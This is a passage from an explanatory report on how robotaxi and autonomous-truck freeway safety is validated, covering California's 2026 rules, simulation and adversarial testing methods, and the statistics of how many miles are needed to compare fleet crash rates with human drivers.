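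California's requirements are already law. The state finalised its rules on 28 April 2026, more than five months after Waymo opened its freeway service, and they apply a stricter safety-case framework to all manufacturers, according to Covington's *California’s New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). The text of the rules, California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, requires a company applying to deploy its vehicles to submit a "comprehensive description" of its safety case and the evidence behind it. The evidence must cover equipment faults, hazards that arise without a fault, artificial intelligence, cybersecurity and operations. A company must submit an updated description to make certain changes to its approved operating conditions.

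The DMV may consult outside experts but doesn't have to, and these provisions set no acceptable rate for any kind of failure. A description of the safety case also gives reviewers less information than the full case would. How thorough the review is therefore depends largely on how hard the department presses for details, which the rules allow it to request.

The rules require a robotaxi company to drive at least 50,000 autonomous miles on public roads across its intended ODD before it first applies. A company with heavy trucks must drive at least a million miles, half of them under a driverless testing permit, and may drive up to 80% of them outside California. An event that occurs once per 10 million miles has a 0.5% chance of occurring during the robotaxi company's required miles and about a 10% chance during the trucking company's. The required driving is therefore very unlikely to show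 whether a vehicle can handle such an event, so the safety case has to rely on other evidence.

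## How rare freeway events are tested before they happen

Operators test their software on rare events by staging them on closed tracks and simulating them. In a simulation, the software receives recorded or artificial sensor data, controls steering and braking as it would on the road, and moves a virtual car. According to *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations*, neither simulation nor real driving alone provides enough information to decide whether a fleet is ready. The main methods differ in where the dangerous scene comes from.

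| Method | Source of the scene | What the test produces |
|---|---|---|
| Track staging | People, dummies and vehicles following a script | Sensor recordings, and sometimes the real car's response |
| Log replay | A recorded drive, sometimes altered | What a given software release would have done there |
| Crash reconstruction | Police records of a human crash | Whether the ADS would have crashed too |
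| Failure search | An algorithm that makes the traffic more dangerous | Scenes in which the software fails, and in some versions a crash rate |
| Generative simulation | A model trained on video and driving data | Artificial camera and lidar data for scenes the fleet has never met |

### Staging events on a closed track

Waymo stages many of its scenes at Castle, a 113-acre test site in California, which it uses mainly to make recordings for simulation (Waymo, 2022). These scenes have included garbage falling out of a truck ahead and a person stepping from a portable toilet into the street (Waymo, 2020).

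*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes how a crew stages these tests. A written request specifies the speeds, angles and paths. The crew rehearses with only one vehicle or person moving at a time, marks the last point at which the test car can brake, and draws a line that nobody else may cross. It uses dummies instead of people when a scene is too dangerous.

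Engineers then turn the recording into a simulation and run each new software release through it. They can also change the other road users' positions or speeds. For example, if a driver on the track cut in with 30 metres to spare, the engineers could reduce the gap to 10 metres.

Kusano and colleagues write that some high-speed scenes are too dangerous to stage on a track, and that the robotic platforms that carry dummy vehicles are limited in top speed and in how quickly they can move sideways. The team expected a programme for heavy trucks on highways to depend more on fully artificial scenes, which makes the accuracy of the simulated sensors more important.

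### Replaying recorded drives

Log replay can show what would have happened if a test driver had not taken over. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) describes a method in which engineers start the simulated car with the position and speed the real car had just before the driver took over. They feed the recorded sensor data to the driving software and check whether the simulated car's path overlaps with any other road user's.

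Waymo's cars drove 6.1 million miles in 2019 and had 18 actual contacts with other road users or objects. Replay added 29 simulated contacts, according to *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2022). All 47 carried a low risk of injury, but more than 60% of them appeared only in replay.

Replay becomes less reliable as the simulated car departs from the recorded drive, because the other vehicles in the recording can't react to it. Suppose a test driver going 65 mph swerved around debris, but the software would have braked at 3 metres per second squared. A car recorded 25 metres behind would drive through the simulated one about four seconds later. Waymo replaces such a car's recorded path with a model of how a person would respond, so the result depends partly on that model.

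The recorded sensor data also shows the road only from the real car's position. If the simulated car moves one lane to the left, its cameras should have a view past the truck ahead, but the recording doesn't contain that view.

### The fatal crashes in Chandler

Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2021), in *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes*, tested Waymo's software on fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. The city had 107 such crashes from 2008 to 2017. An outside engineering firm reconstructed the vehicles' movements from police reports, photographs and any data the vehicles had stored, without knowing that Waymo would use its work. After exclusions, 72 crashes remained.

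The researchers called the road user who made the first unexpected move the initiator and the one who had to react the responder. They replaced one human driver at a time with the simulated Waymo system and timed its approach so that the two vehicles would collide if neither reacted. The other driver never braked or swerved, which made the test harder. The researchers ran each case five times and kept the worst result.

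As the initiator, the system avoided all 52 crashes by obeying red lights, staying in its lane and waiting for safe gaps. As the responder, it avoided 82% of crashes (32 of 39), 20 of them without an emergency manoeuvre, and made four less severe. The other three were unchanged, and in each, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind.

These results are good evidence that the software avoided the ordinary mistakes that kill people on Chandler's streets, but weak evidence about freeways in 2026. The study used Waymo's software from February 2021 and covered one suburban area with dry roads and speed limits of 45 mph or less. Even on similar roads, a system that failed in 5% of initiator cases would have a 7% chance of passing all 52.

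The study also left out crashes on roads that had since changed so much, for instance through construction, that Waymo's map no longer matched them. It included only human drivers' crashes. The researchers acknowledge that a widely deployed ADS might crash in different ways, and Waymo's later entries into coned-off lanes are a good example.

### Comparison with an attentive driver

Police reported that many of the Chandler drivers were impaired, so outperforming them is a low standard. Waymo therefore also compares its system with NIEON, a model driver that is "non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict". Scanlon and colleagues point out that no real person always drives like this, because everyone occasionally looks away from the road.

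The model takes over at the speed and position that the Waymo car has when the conflict begins, so the comparison covers only the emergency response. Its response time depends on how quickly the danger becomes clear:

response time = a + b × (T₂ − T₁)

Here T₁ is the moment of the first surprising sign, T₂ is when the danger is plain, and a and b come from recordings of attentive human drivers. The model's braking then builds up over about 0.3 seconds to 8.3 metres per second squared. From 65 mph, it would stop about 55 metres after it began to brake. Waymo also simulates the model braking while swerving left and while swerving right, and uses the best of the three outcomes. This makes the standard stricter, since a real driver can choose only one manoeuvre.

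Scanlon and colleagues applied the model to the 16 Chandler cases in which Waymo's system had needed an emergency manoeuvre. Waymo's system avoided 12 of the crashes and the model avoided 10. Compared with the original crashes, Waymo's system reduced the risk of serious injury by 93% and the model by 84%. A difference of two crashes in 16 is small, though the injury risk was lower with Waymo's system in every case.

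Before starting driverless service in San Francisco and central Phoenix, Waymo ran a much larger comparison, with more than 13,000 scenes in 35 groups. Kusano and colleagues report that the system did at least as well as NIEON on both collisions and serious injuries in every group, which was the acceptance criterion. The scenes were set on streets with speed limits of 30 mph or less.

The scoring would need to change for freeways. The collision count leaves out impacts to the rear of the car and collisions while it is stationary. The serious-injury count includes rear impacts, but neither count covers a second crash with a vehicle that wasn't part of the original conflict, for example after the car has braked hard or changed lanes. These omissions are a reasonable simplification at 30 mph. On a freeway, if a robotaxi stops in time for a mattress, the car behind may hit it at high speed, and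 the test would still count as a success. When Waymo announced the launch of its freeway service, it cited "comprehensive testing" but gave no results.

### Estimating a crash rate from dangerous scenes

A library of 13,000 difficult scenes can't provide a crash rate, because it doesn't include how often each scene occurs on the road. To estimate a rate, engineers need a probability for each scene. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) gives the standard definition, which for a list of separate scenes is:

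crash rate = Σ p(x) × I(x)

Here p(x) is the probability of scene x in natural traffic, and I(x) is 1 if the car crashes and 0 if it doesn't. The simplest way to estimate the rate is to draw scenes at random from p and count the crashes, but nearly all the scenes will be uneventful.

With importance sampling, engineers draw scenes from a different distribution, q, in which dangerous scenes are common. They then multiply each crash by p(x)/q(x) to correct for having drawn that scene too often:

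estimated crash rate = (1/n) × Σ I(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

The table shows the average number of crashes expected in an invented example with 10,000 simulated scenes. For simplicity, the car in this example never crashes in ordinary traffic.

| Scene | Share on the road (p) | Share in the test (q) | Weight (p/q) | Chance of a crash | Crashes in the test | Weighted crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
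| Ordinary traffic | 99.89% | 20% | 4.99 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sudden cut-in | 0.1% | 40% | 0.0025 | 1% | 40 | 0.1 |
| Hidden stopped car | 0.01% | 40% | 0.00025 | 20% | 800 | 0.2 |

The car crashes in 840 of the 10,000 test scenes, but the weights of those crashes add up to 0.3. The estimated rate is therefore 3 crashes per 100,000 scenes, which is also the true rate in the example. If the engineers had drawn 10,000 scenes from natural traffic, they would have had a 74% chance of seeing no crashes. They would need about 10 million natural scenes to match the weighted test's standard error of about 6%.

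If p is wrong, the estimate will be wrong too. For example, if hidden stopped cars are five times as common as the engineers believe, the true rate is 11 crashes per 100,000 scenes, but the test still gives 3. Running more simulations would not correct this error, but it would make the estimate look more certain.

The estimate is similarly wrong if q leaves out a kind of event. Suppose one scene in 20,000 contains a coned-off lane, and the car drives into it and crashes half the time. This adds 2.5 crashes per 100,000 scenes, raising the true rate from 3 to 5.5. If q contains no coned-off lanes, the estimate stays at 3.

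Including coned-off lanes in the test scenes hardly helps if they are very rare. If one test scene in a million had one, 99% of 10,000-scene tests would include none. In the few tests where the car crashed in one, that crash would have a weight of 50 and raise the estimated crash rate to about 500 per 100,000 scenes. The estimate would be right on average across thousands of tests, but almost any single test would give a badly wrong one.

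### Training the traffic to be dangerous

Importance sampling is harder for whole drives than for single scenes because the weight of a drive is the product of the weights for every move that the engineers made more or less likely. If 20 vehicles each choose a move every second, a one-minute drive has 1,200 moves. If each move's weight were randomly 5% above or below 1, the weights of two drives would differ more than tenfold about a third of the time, and a few drives would dominate the estimate.

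Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, avoided this by changing the behaviour of only selected vehicles at critical moments, while the other vehicles drove naturally. This can work because most serious crashes involve few vehicles. In the United States in 2018, crashes involving one or two vehicles accounted for about 91.5% of fatal injuries.

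Feng, Sun and colleagues, in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), trained a neural network to choose those moments and moves. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and adjusts its behaviour according to a reward. The network's reward was higher when the weighted crash estimate varied less, so it in effect learned a good q. Ordinary reinforcement learning works poorly here because almost every moment of driving is uneventful and gives the network no information about crashes. Dense reinforcement learning removes the uneventful moments from the training data and joins the critical ones together.

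On a simulated two-lane highway, the trained traffic caused a crash in about one test in 300, compared with one in 6 million in natural traffic. After weighting, the two crash rates agreed. Estimating the crash rate to a set precision took about 91,000 tests on average with the trained traffic and 190 million with natural traffic. The researchers also drove a real car on a 4-kilometre highway track while a computer supplied virtual traffic around it, which allows dangerous tests without endangering other drivers.

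Faster testing doesn't correct wrong estimates of how likely each behaviour is in real traffic. Feng and colleagues based the natural behaviour in their 2021 study on recordings of highway driving in daylight, on dry roads, at 45 to 89 mph. Their simulated drivers could brake at no more than 4 metres per second squared, about half as hard as in an emergency stop. The resulting crash rate wouldn't include night-time pile-ups on wet roads, however many drives the researchers simulated.

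### Searching only for failures

Engineers who want to find failures rather than measure a rate can leave out the weights. In one experiment, Feng and colleagues let a network control the eight vehicles nearest the car and rewarded it only for making the car crash. Ordinary reinforcement learning made no progress, but the dense version learned to cause crashes.

Such a search can find attacks that no real driver would make. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) compares generated crashes with real ones. In real crashes, drivers typically brake harder as the collision approaches, but two earlier generation methods produced vehicles that mostly accelerated into the conflict. Engineers could waste months preparing a car for such traffic, or make it too cautious.

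Waymo uses a fixed library of scenes for its comparison with NIEON, rather than a search of this kind. Kusano and colleagues accept that such a search is useful for discovering new failures, but it would choose different scenes for each release, so the scores wouldn't be comparable. Waymo looks for new failures with other simulations. The drawback of a fixed library is that engineers may gradually fit the software to it.

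### An outside assessment of open-source software

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is an unusually complete example of testing by outsiders. The University of Michigan researchers tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, without using any knowledge of how it works inside.

The first part resembled a driving test of 14 skills, with 33 to 99 cases for each. The researchers ran every case three times, and a collision in any run meant failing that skill. Autoware passed six of the 14, including responding to a car cutting in and to a stopped vehicle partly blocking the lane. Among the skills it failed, its collision rate ranged from under 3% of cases for unprotected left turns to 79% for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

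In the second part, Autoware drove about 3,500 laps in simulated traffic that importance sampling had made more dangerous. Its estimated crash rate was 3.01 × 10⁻³ per mile, or one crash every 332 miles, which is about a thousand times the human rate the researchers used for comparison.

The laps also revealed unsafe behaviour that the researchers had not written tests for. If another car edged into a small roundabout at one particular position relative to the Autoware car, the software planned a new path and then got stuck. The developers fixed this after the researchers reported it. Autoware also kept going when it had the right of way, even if an aggressive driver was clearly not going to yield. It also stopped in a junction for a car facing a red light, because its predictions ignored traffic signals, a limitation already listed in the Autoware manual.

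The crash rate can't be applied to Waymo or Aurora, whose systems are probably far better. It also can't be applied to freeways, because the simulation used urban roads with a 30 mph limit, in daylight and good weather. The researchers gave Autoware the exact positions of all other road users, so its crashes came from bad decisions rather than missed objects. The assessment does show that outsiders can test a driving system without access to its code. No equivalent assessment of a commercial freeway fleet appears to be public.

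### Scenes from a generative model

A generative model can create sensor data for events that a fleet has never recorded. Waymo announced the Waymo World Model in February 2026, having adapted it from Genie 3, Google DeepMind's general model for generating interactive 3D scenes. Engineers can specify how the simulated car drives, place other road users, change the road layout, or describe a scene in words. The model then generates matching camera and lidar data.

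In one of Waymo's examples, the car avoids a wrong-way vehicle in a scene that starts from a real event and continues with generated images. In another, the car gets around a vehicle stopped in a freeway lane amid fast traffic. The model can also convert ordinary dashcam video into the data that Waymo's sensors would have produced. Unlike plain replay, it can generate a plausible view when the car leaves its recorded path.

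The main uncertainty is whether the generated data is realistic in the ways that affect the test. Genie 3 learned from videos, which contain no lidar, so Waymo trained the model further to produce it. For a very rare object, there may be no real lidar recording to compare with. A real tyre 150 metres away may return less than one lidar point per sweep on average. If the model generated five clean points in every sweep, the test would be much easier than detecting the tyre on a real road. Waymo's announcement contains no measurements of how closely the generated data matches reality.

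Generated scenes don't come with a probability of occurring on the road. An engineer can generate a thousand tornado scenes and a thousand lane-closure scenes, but the model doesn't establish which event the fleet will meet more often.

### Work zones from dashcam videos

ROADWork is a public collection of dashcam videos filmed in work zones in American cities. Ghosh and colleagues used a method called Dash2Sim to turn 4,375 of these videos into 4,244 simulated scenes.

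A single camera doesn't directly record distance, so the software first works out each scene's scale and location by matching the video with Google Street View images taken at known positions nearby. It then places cones, barriers and vehicles in three dimensions and adds a public road map. To check the result, the researchers replay and score the human driver's route in the simulator. The driver got through safely, so a poor score probably means an error in the reconstruction or the map. Only 2,201 scenes passed, and the researchers tested planners on just those.

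A further experiment suggests why the planners did badly. The researchers normally counted only the lanes along the human driver's route as drivable. When they counted every mapped lane, the best planner's score rose from 57.5 to 68.8, and it left the drivable area in 1.2% of scenes instead of 17.8%. It had mostly stayed on mapped roads, but not in the lanes that the work zone left open. This resembles Waymo's problem on freeways, although these were only research planners.

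The collection has limits for freeway testing. It contains 724.5 kilometres of driving in 35.2 hours, an average of about 13 mph, so few scenes can show traffic at full freeway speed. A scene can also be 3 to 9 metres out of place on the map, and a freeway lane is only 3.7 metres wide. The replay check should catch many of these errors, but it may also remove valid scenes in which the temporary route differed most from the map. A larger collection with faster traffic would be valuable, and an operator could build one by applying the same method to dashcam videos from freeway closures.

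### How much of the road a test library covers

The number of scenes in a library is a poor measure of coverage, because thousands of them may be small variations on one event. Testing every variation isn't possible, because ten properties of a lane closure, such as cone spacing, lighting and traffic, with five values each, give nearly 10 million combinations. Waymo instead divides scenes into groups and picks representative examples, which works if the engineers know which differences matter.

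A better measure is the share of new road events already in the library. Kusano and colleagues reviewed 419 events in which a test driver took over and a simulation indicated that the car would otherwise have collided after someone else's surprising move. The library lacked 106 of these events, or 25%. Of the missing events, 46 involved vehicles leaving parking spaces or driveways in unusual ways.

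Waymo added scenes to cover the missing events, but the next batch may still include events that the library lacks. Measuring how much the library has improved would require a new set of events. For freeways, the most informative measure would be the monthly share of newly encountered lane closures that differ from every closure in the library.

The share of past crashes that a test covers is easier to calculate but less informative, because it leaves out mistakes that don't end in a crash. The 14 skills in the Michigan assessment correspond to crash types that made up 63.3% of reported crashes in the surrounding county.

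### Checking the simulator against the road

Before each new driverless service begins, Waymo repeats about 70 simulated scenes on a track, using the same software. Kusano and colleagues give two conditions for trusting the simulator. It must produce at least as many collisions as the track tests, and in most scenes the simulated car must be level with or ahead of the real car at every moment, which usually means it brakes no earlier.

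These conditions are meant to make the simulator overstate risk, but the first compares only totals. Suppose the simulated car hits eight dummies and the real car hits five. The simulator passes, even if three of the real collisions happened in scenes where the simulated car stopped in time. A scene-by-scene comparison would reveal this. The track tests also use only soft dummies of pedestrians and cyclists, so they don't check how accurately the simulator reproduces a 65 mph lane change or a truck hiding a row of cones.

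Waymo also accounts for computing delays. A simulator can pause while the software computes, but a real car keeps moving, so Waymo gives each part of the simulated software a delay that its real counterpart exceeds only 5% of the time. An extra tenth of a second matters more on a freeway, because a car at 65 mph travels 2.9 metres in that time.

Simulated traffic must itself be checked against real traffic. In the Michigan simulation, human-driven cars crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in the state's records, and Liu and colleagues found a similar mix of crash types. That is a good match for how human drivers interact with each other, but weaker evidence about how they respond to a robotaxi that hesitates or stops unexpectedly. The researchers say the two main gaps between simulation and the road are the realism of simulated sensors and of human behaviour.

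### Events nobody has imagined

Testing can find unexpected combinations of things that the simulator already contains. Random traffic eventually produced the position that left Autoware stuck in a roundabout, which nobody had written a test for, because the simulator contained roundabouts and impatient drivers. A simulator without patrol cars that hold back traffic could run for a billion miles without producing the situation on Interstate 280. Generative models loosen this limit because they learn from much more varied scenes than engineers would write by hand.

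The test also needs a rule that counts driving into a closed lane as a failure, because a simulated robotaxi may not hit anything if the lane is empty.

Operators could measure how well their software handles unfamiliar events by asking outsiders, such as road crews and highway patrol officers, to design scenes that the engineers don't see until the release is final. If the car handled 300 such scenes without a failure, operators could be 95% confident that it fails in fewer than 1% of similar scenes. The result wouldn't cover events that the outsiders had also failed to think of, and it wouldn't establish how often the scenes occur on real freeways, which operators have to measure by driving.

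## How many freeway miles it takes to show that a fleet is safe

The number of freeway miles needed to show that a fleet is safe depends mainly on how rare the events being compared are. A large fleet can drive enough freeway miles in a few months to compare its injury crashes with those of human drivers, but comparing fatal crashes takes hundreds of millions of miles.

### The rule of three

Suppose a human-driven car on some freeway network is in a fatal crash once per 200 million miles on average, and a driverless fleet is exactly as dangerous. In any one mile, a car in the fleet has a 1 in 200 million chance of a fatal crash. The chance that the fleet drives n miles without one is

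(1 − 1/200,000,000)ⁿ ≈ e^(−n/200,000,000)

A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have a 37% chance of driving 200 million miles without a fatal crash, a 14% chance of driving 400 million and a 5% chance of driving 600 million. So if a fleet drives 600 million miles without a fatal crash, statisticians say with 95% confidence that its fatal crash rate is no higher than the human one. This means that a fleet with a higher rate would have less than a 5% chance of such a record, not that there is a 95% probability that the fleet is safe.

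The same reasoning works for any rate. If crashes occur λ times per mile, the chance of none in n miles is e^(−λn), which falls to 5% when λn equals the natural logarithm of 20, or almost exactly 3. After n miles without a crash, the highest rate still compatible with the record is therefore

λ ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. It assumes that crashes form a Poisson process, in which they occur independently and at a constant rate. Both assumptions are doubtful for a driverless fleet.

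Even a good fleet can easily fail this test. A fleet with half the human rate of fatal crashes would have only a 22% chance of driving 600 million miles without one, and a fleet with a tenth of the human rate would have a 74% chance.

### The origin of the mileage argument

*Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock (2016), made this argument well known. They concluded that autonomous vehicles would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their reliability in terms of deaths and injuries. The fleets of the time would have needed tens or even hundreds of years to drive that far, so they argued that test-driving alone could not provide enough evidence before a public launch.

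The United States had 32,028 road deaths over about 3 trillion miles in 2013, according to Fortune (2016), or one per 94 million miles. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive about 280 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. No developer had then logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles. Paddock warned that even 10 million would be too few for statistical conclusions. Human drivers would average only about 0.1 deaths over that distance.

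The calculation is older. Goodall (2014), in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes*, credits Bryant Walker Smith with a figure of 300 million miles without a fatal crash. Smith used 99% confidence, which replaces the 3 in the rule with 4.6. For heavy trucks, Goodall gives 241 million miles without a fatal crash, or 2.6 million without any crash. Aurora's 440,000 driverless miles by June 2026 are about a sixth of the 2.6 million. A fleet of 1,000 trucks, each covering 100,000 miles a year, would reach 241 million miles in about two and a half years.

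### Human crash rates on freeways

To use the rule, an evaluator needs to know how often human drivers crash on the same kind of road. *From Stoplights to On-Ramps* (Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues, 2025) provides the first benchmarks designed specifically to evaluate an ADS on freeways. All five authors work for Waymo, which has an interest in the comparison, but they used public data that anyone can check.

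They took police-reported crashes and mileage estimates for 2023 from five areas: Phoenix, Los Angeles, San Francisco to San José, Austin and Atlanta. They included only moving passenger vehicles and used road names and coordinates to separate freeway crashes from the rest.

| Outcome on freeways | Phoenix (lowest) | Atlanta (highest) |
|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.7 per million miles | 2.4 per million miles |
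| An airbag deploys in any vehicle | 0.355 per million miles | 1.033 per million miles |
| Someone dies | 5 per billion miles | 14 per billion miles |

The injury rates include an adjustment for the roughly 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. The fatal rates are less certain than they appear in the table, because the paper's discussion gives them as 4 and 15 instead. In the journal version, Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues (2026) put Atlanta's injury rate at 2.3 per million miles and San Diego's, the lowest, at 0.7.

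These rates count vehicles in crashes, not crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there is one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. A fleet's record is like the individual driver's, because it includes every crash that one of its cars is in but only its own cars' miles. Comparing that record with human crashes per mile would make the fleet look nearly twice as dangerous as it is.

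Fatal crash rates vary enough between cities that the choice of benchmark can reverse a conclusion about a fleet's safety. Scanlon and colleagues point out that a fleet with 15 fatal crashes per billion miles in Phoenix would look about average compared with Atlanta's drivers, although it would be more than three times as dangerous as Phoenix's. They do not establish why the cities differ, but traffic density, speeds, weather and road design are all plausible reasons.

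Risk also depends on when a fleet drives. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, in *High-resolution urban fatal crash rate benchmarks for automated driving system assessment*, studied fatal crashes in the 50 most populous American urban areas. They found that driving on weekend nights was 6.2 times as risky as driving on weekdays in the daytime. Compared with an all-hours benchmark, a fleet that does most of its freeway driving on weekday afternoons would look safer than it is.

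### What one or two crashes do to the answer

If a fleet has had one crash, an evaluator looks for the rate at which one crash or none would have only a 5% chance. With m as the number of crashes expected at that rate, the condition is

e^(−m) × (1 + m) = 0.05

The solution is m = 4.74, which replaces the 3 in the rule. With two crashes, the number becomes 6.30. The table applies these numbers to Phoenix freeways.

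| Outcome | Human rate | Miles needed with no crash | With one crash | With two crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.7 per million | 4.3 million | 6.8 million | 9.0 million |
| Airbag | 0.355 per million | 8.4 million | 13 million | 18 million |
| Serious injury or death | Below 0.10 per million | Over 30 million | Over 47 million | Over 63 million |
| Death | 5 per billion | 600 million | 950 million | 1.26 billion |

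The row for serious injuries is a lower limit because Waymo's benchmark of 0.10 per million miles is for surface streets in Phoenix, and Scanlon and colleagues found lower rates on freeways than on surface streets at every level of severity.

If a tenth of Waymo's 6 million weekly miles were on freeways, its fleet would take about seven weeks to reach 4.3 million freeway miles, a year to reach 30 million and 19 years to reach 600 million. One fatal crash would add another 11 years, even if Waymo's car was not at fault.

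On each attempt, a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers has a 5% chance of completing 600 million miles without a crash. If its operator restarts the count after each crash, on the grounds that engineers have fixed the cause, the fleet would eventually pass with enough restarts. An evaluator who allows restarts therefore needs separate evidence that the fixes worked.

### Showing that a fleet is safer, not just no worse

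Most people would probably want a driverless fleet to be clearly safer than human drivers. The distance needed to show this depends on how much safer it really is. With h as the human crash rate and a as the fleet's, a standard formula gives the required miles as

n = (1.96√h + 0.84√a)² / (h − a)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% chance of finding a difference when none exists, and the 0.84 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The table again uses Phoenix rates. The formula is only approximate when crash counts are as small as those in the last row.

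| True reduction in crashes | Crashes human drivers would average over the distance | Miles needed for injury crashes | Miles needed for fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 116 | 165 million | 23 billion |
| 50% | 26 | 37 million | 5.2 billion |
| 75% | 10 | 14 million | 2.0 billion |
| 90% | 6 | 9 million | 1.2 billion |

Scanlon and colleagues report similar figures for fatal crashes. Across their five areas, a fleet that prevents a quarter of fatal crashes would need 8.4 to 21.4 billion freeway miles to show it, and a fleet that prevents three-quarters would need 0.7 to 1.9 billion. For all police-reported crashes, a fleet would need 21 to 75 million miles if it prevents a quarter and 1.8 to 6.5 million if it prevents three-quarters. They advise against relying on police-reported crashes because many minor crashes go unreported.

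Waymo says that it hasn't driven enough miles anywhere to test its effect on deaths, and that its freeway mileage is still too limited for a separate comparison.

### Why a good record in minor crashes may not predict deaths

Counting injury and airbag crashes gives an answer much sooner than counting deaths, but these crashes may be a poor substitute for deaths. Scanlon and colleagues found that fatal freeway crashes are mostly of different types from the ones that cause minor damage.

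| Type of freeway crash | Share of police-reported crashes | Share of fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|
| One vehicle runs into the back of another | 45–53% | 9–23% |
| Vehicles collide sideways, as in a bad lane change | 20–35% | 8–21% |
| Single vehicle | 6–12% | 21–26% |
| Pedestrian | 1% or less | 9–21% |
| Vehicles travelling in opposite directions | Rare | 5–11% |

Suppose, with invented figures that roughly fit these ranges, that rear-end and sideways collisions make up 75% of reported crashes and 30% of fatal ones, while single-vehicle, pedestrian and opposite-direction crashes make up 10% of reported crashes and 50% of fatal ones. Suppose also that a fleet has 90% fewer crashes than human drivers in the first group, twice as many in the second and the same number of all other types. It would then have 57.5% fewer reported crashes than human drivers but 23% more fatal ones.

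The absence of a particular type of deadly crash is also weak evidence of safety while the fleet is small. If 15% of fatal freeway crashes in Phoenix involve pedestrians, human drivers would average about 0.04 fatal pedestrian crashes in 50 million freeway miles. A fleet ten times as dangerous to pedestrians would still have a 69% chance of having none over the same distance.

A fleet could also reduce deaths by more than it reduces minor crashes, because an ADS should avoid most of the deadly single-vehicle crashes that speeding, drunk or sleepy drivers cause. Scanlon and colleagues found that rear-end collisions were also among the main types of fatal freeway crash in the 50 urban areas, along with single-vehicle crashes and secondary crashes, in which a vehicle is hit after the first impact between others. A record in minor crashes is therefore useful evidence about some causes of death,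 but an evaluator can't assume that the same percentage reduction applies to deaths.

### How far surface-street miles can count

Waymo's 271 million driverless miles are useful evidence about the fleet's safety on freeways, even though most of them were probably on surface streets, because the cars use the same sensors, computers and much of the same software on both kinds of road. For example, a camera that fails once in a million miles on city streets probably fails about as often on a freeway.

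The human benchmark has to come from freeways. In the five areas, human drivers had 1.7 to 2.8 times as many injury crashes per mile on surface streets as on freeways. Suppose a fleet had 1.4 injury crashes per million freeway miles in Phoenix. It would look 28% safer than human drivers if compared with Waymo's surface-street benchmark for the city, 1.95, even though its injury crash rate would be twice the human rate on freeways.

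The harm from each mistake also rises with speed. In *Rise of the machines*, a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash of a level 4 vehicle to the police. They answered yes or maybe for 14% of the crashes in which the vehicle was stopped and 55% of those in which it was going 45 mph or faster. Their data run from 2021 to 2024, when Waymo's driverless cars did not yet use freeways, so their independent finding that Waymo crashes less than human drivers doesn't cover freeways either.

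One option is to count each surface-street mile as a fraction of a freeway mile. At one-tenth, 271 million surface-street miles count as 27 million freeway miles, and at one-hundredth they count as 2.7 million. The surface-street record can't show which fraction is right, so the result can depend on which one is chosen.

A better approach is to use the surface-street record to predict the fleet's crash rate on freeways, then test that prediction. Suppose the fleet has 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers on surface streets. In 10 million miles on Phoenix freeways, human drivers would average 7 injury crashes, so the fleet should average 1.4 if the same reduction applies. Five or more crashes would have only a 1.4% chance under this prediction, so they would be strong evidence that the surface-street result does not apply to freeways. One or two crashes would make the prediction more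 credible for injuries, though not necessarily for deaths.

### Credibility weighting

Insurers have long had to set prices for customers with short records, and they do it by mixing the customer's own record with the average of a larger group. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, applies this method, called credibility weighting, to driverless fleets in different cities:

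Z = w / (w + K)

estimated rate = Z × own rate + (1 − Z) × average rate

Here w is the number of miles driven in the city, Z is the weight given to the city's own record, and K is the mileage at which that weight reaches one half. K is small if the true rate differs between cities, and large if the rate within one city fluctuates a lot.

Jang used 648 Waymo crashes that the company had reported to federal regulators for June 2025 to April 2026. The average across four cities was 5.59 per million miles, a figure that includes many minor crashes. Austin had 74 crashes in an estimated 7.29 million miles, or 10.15 per million. Jang gave Austin's record a weight of 0.115, which corresponds to a K of about 56 million miles. The estimated rate for Austin is then

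0.115 × 10.15 + 0.885 × 5.59 ≈ 6.1 per million miles

The example is more useful for illustrating the method than for judging Waymo's safety in Austin, because Jang had to estimate each city's mileage from its share of Waymo's earlier driving. Waymo's totals imply that it drove about 10 million miles in Austin in the first half of 2026 alone, so the estimate of 7.29 million miles is probably too low and the 10.15 figure too high.

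If an insurer treated freeways as another city with the same K, a record of 5 million freeway miles would get a weight of only 8%. The other 92% of the estimate would come from surface streets, which is reasonable only if freeways are about as similar to those cities as the cities are to each other. To account for differences, Jang's fuller model gives more weight to places with similar roads, people and human crash histories. But with only four cities, it predicted no better than a model that treated them as interchangeable, and Jang calculates that it would take about 12 to detect an advantage over a simpler measure of similarity. Jang also warns that the model could miss failures particular to an ADS, such as those around construction zones and emergency vehicles. Waymo's cars failed in both situations on freeways in 2026.

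### Software updates and new cities

Assuming a constant crash rate is reasonable for human drivers, whose habits change slowly, but Jang points out that each software release can change a fleet's crash rate overnight.

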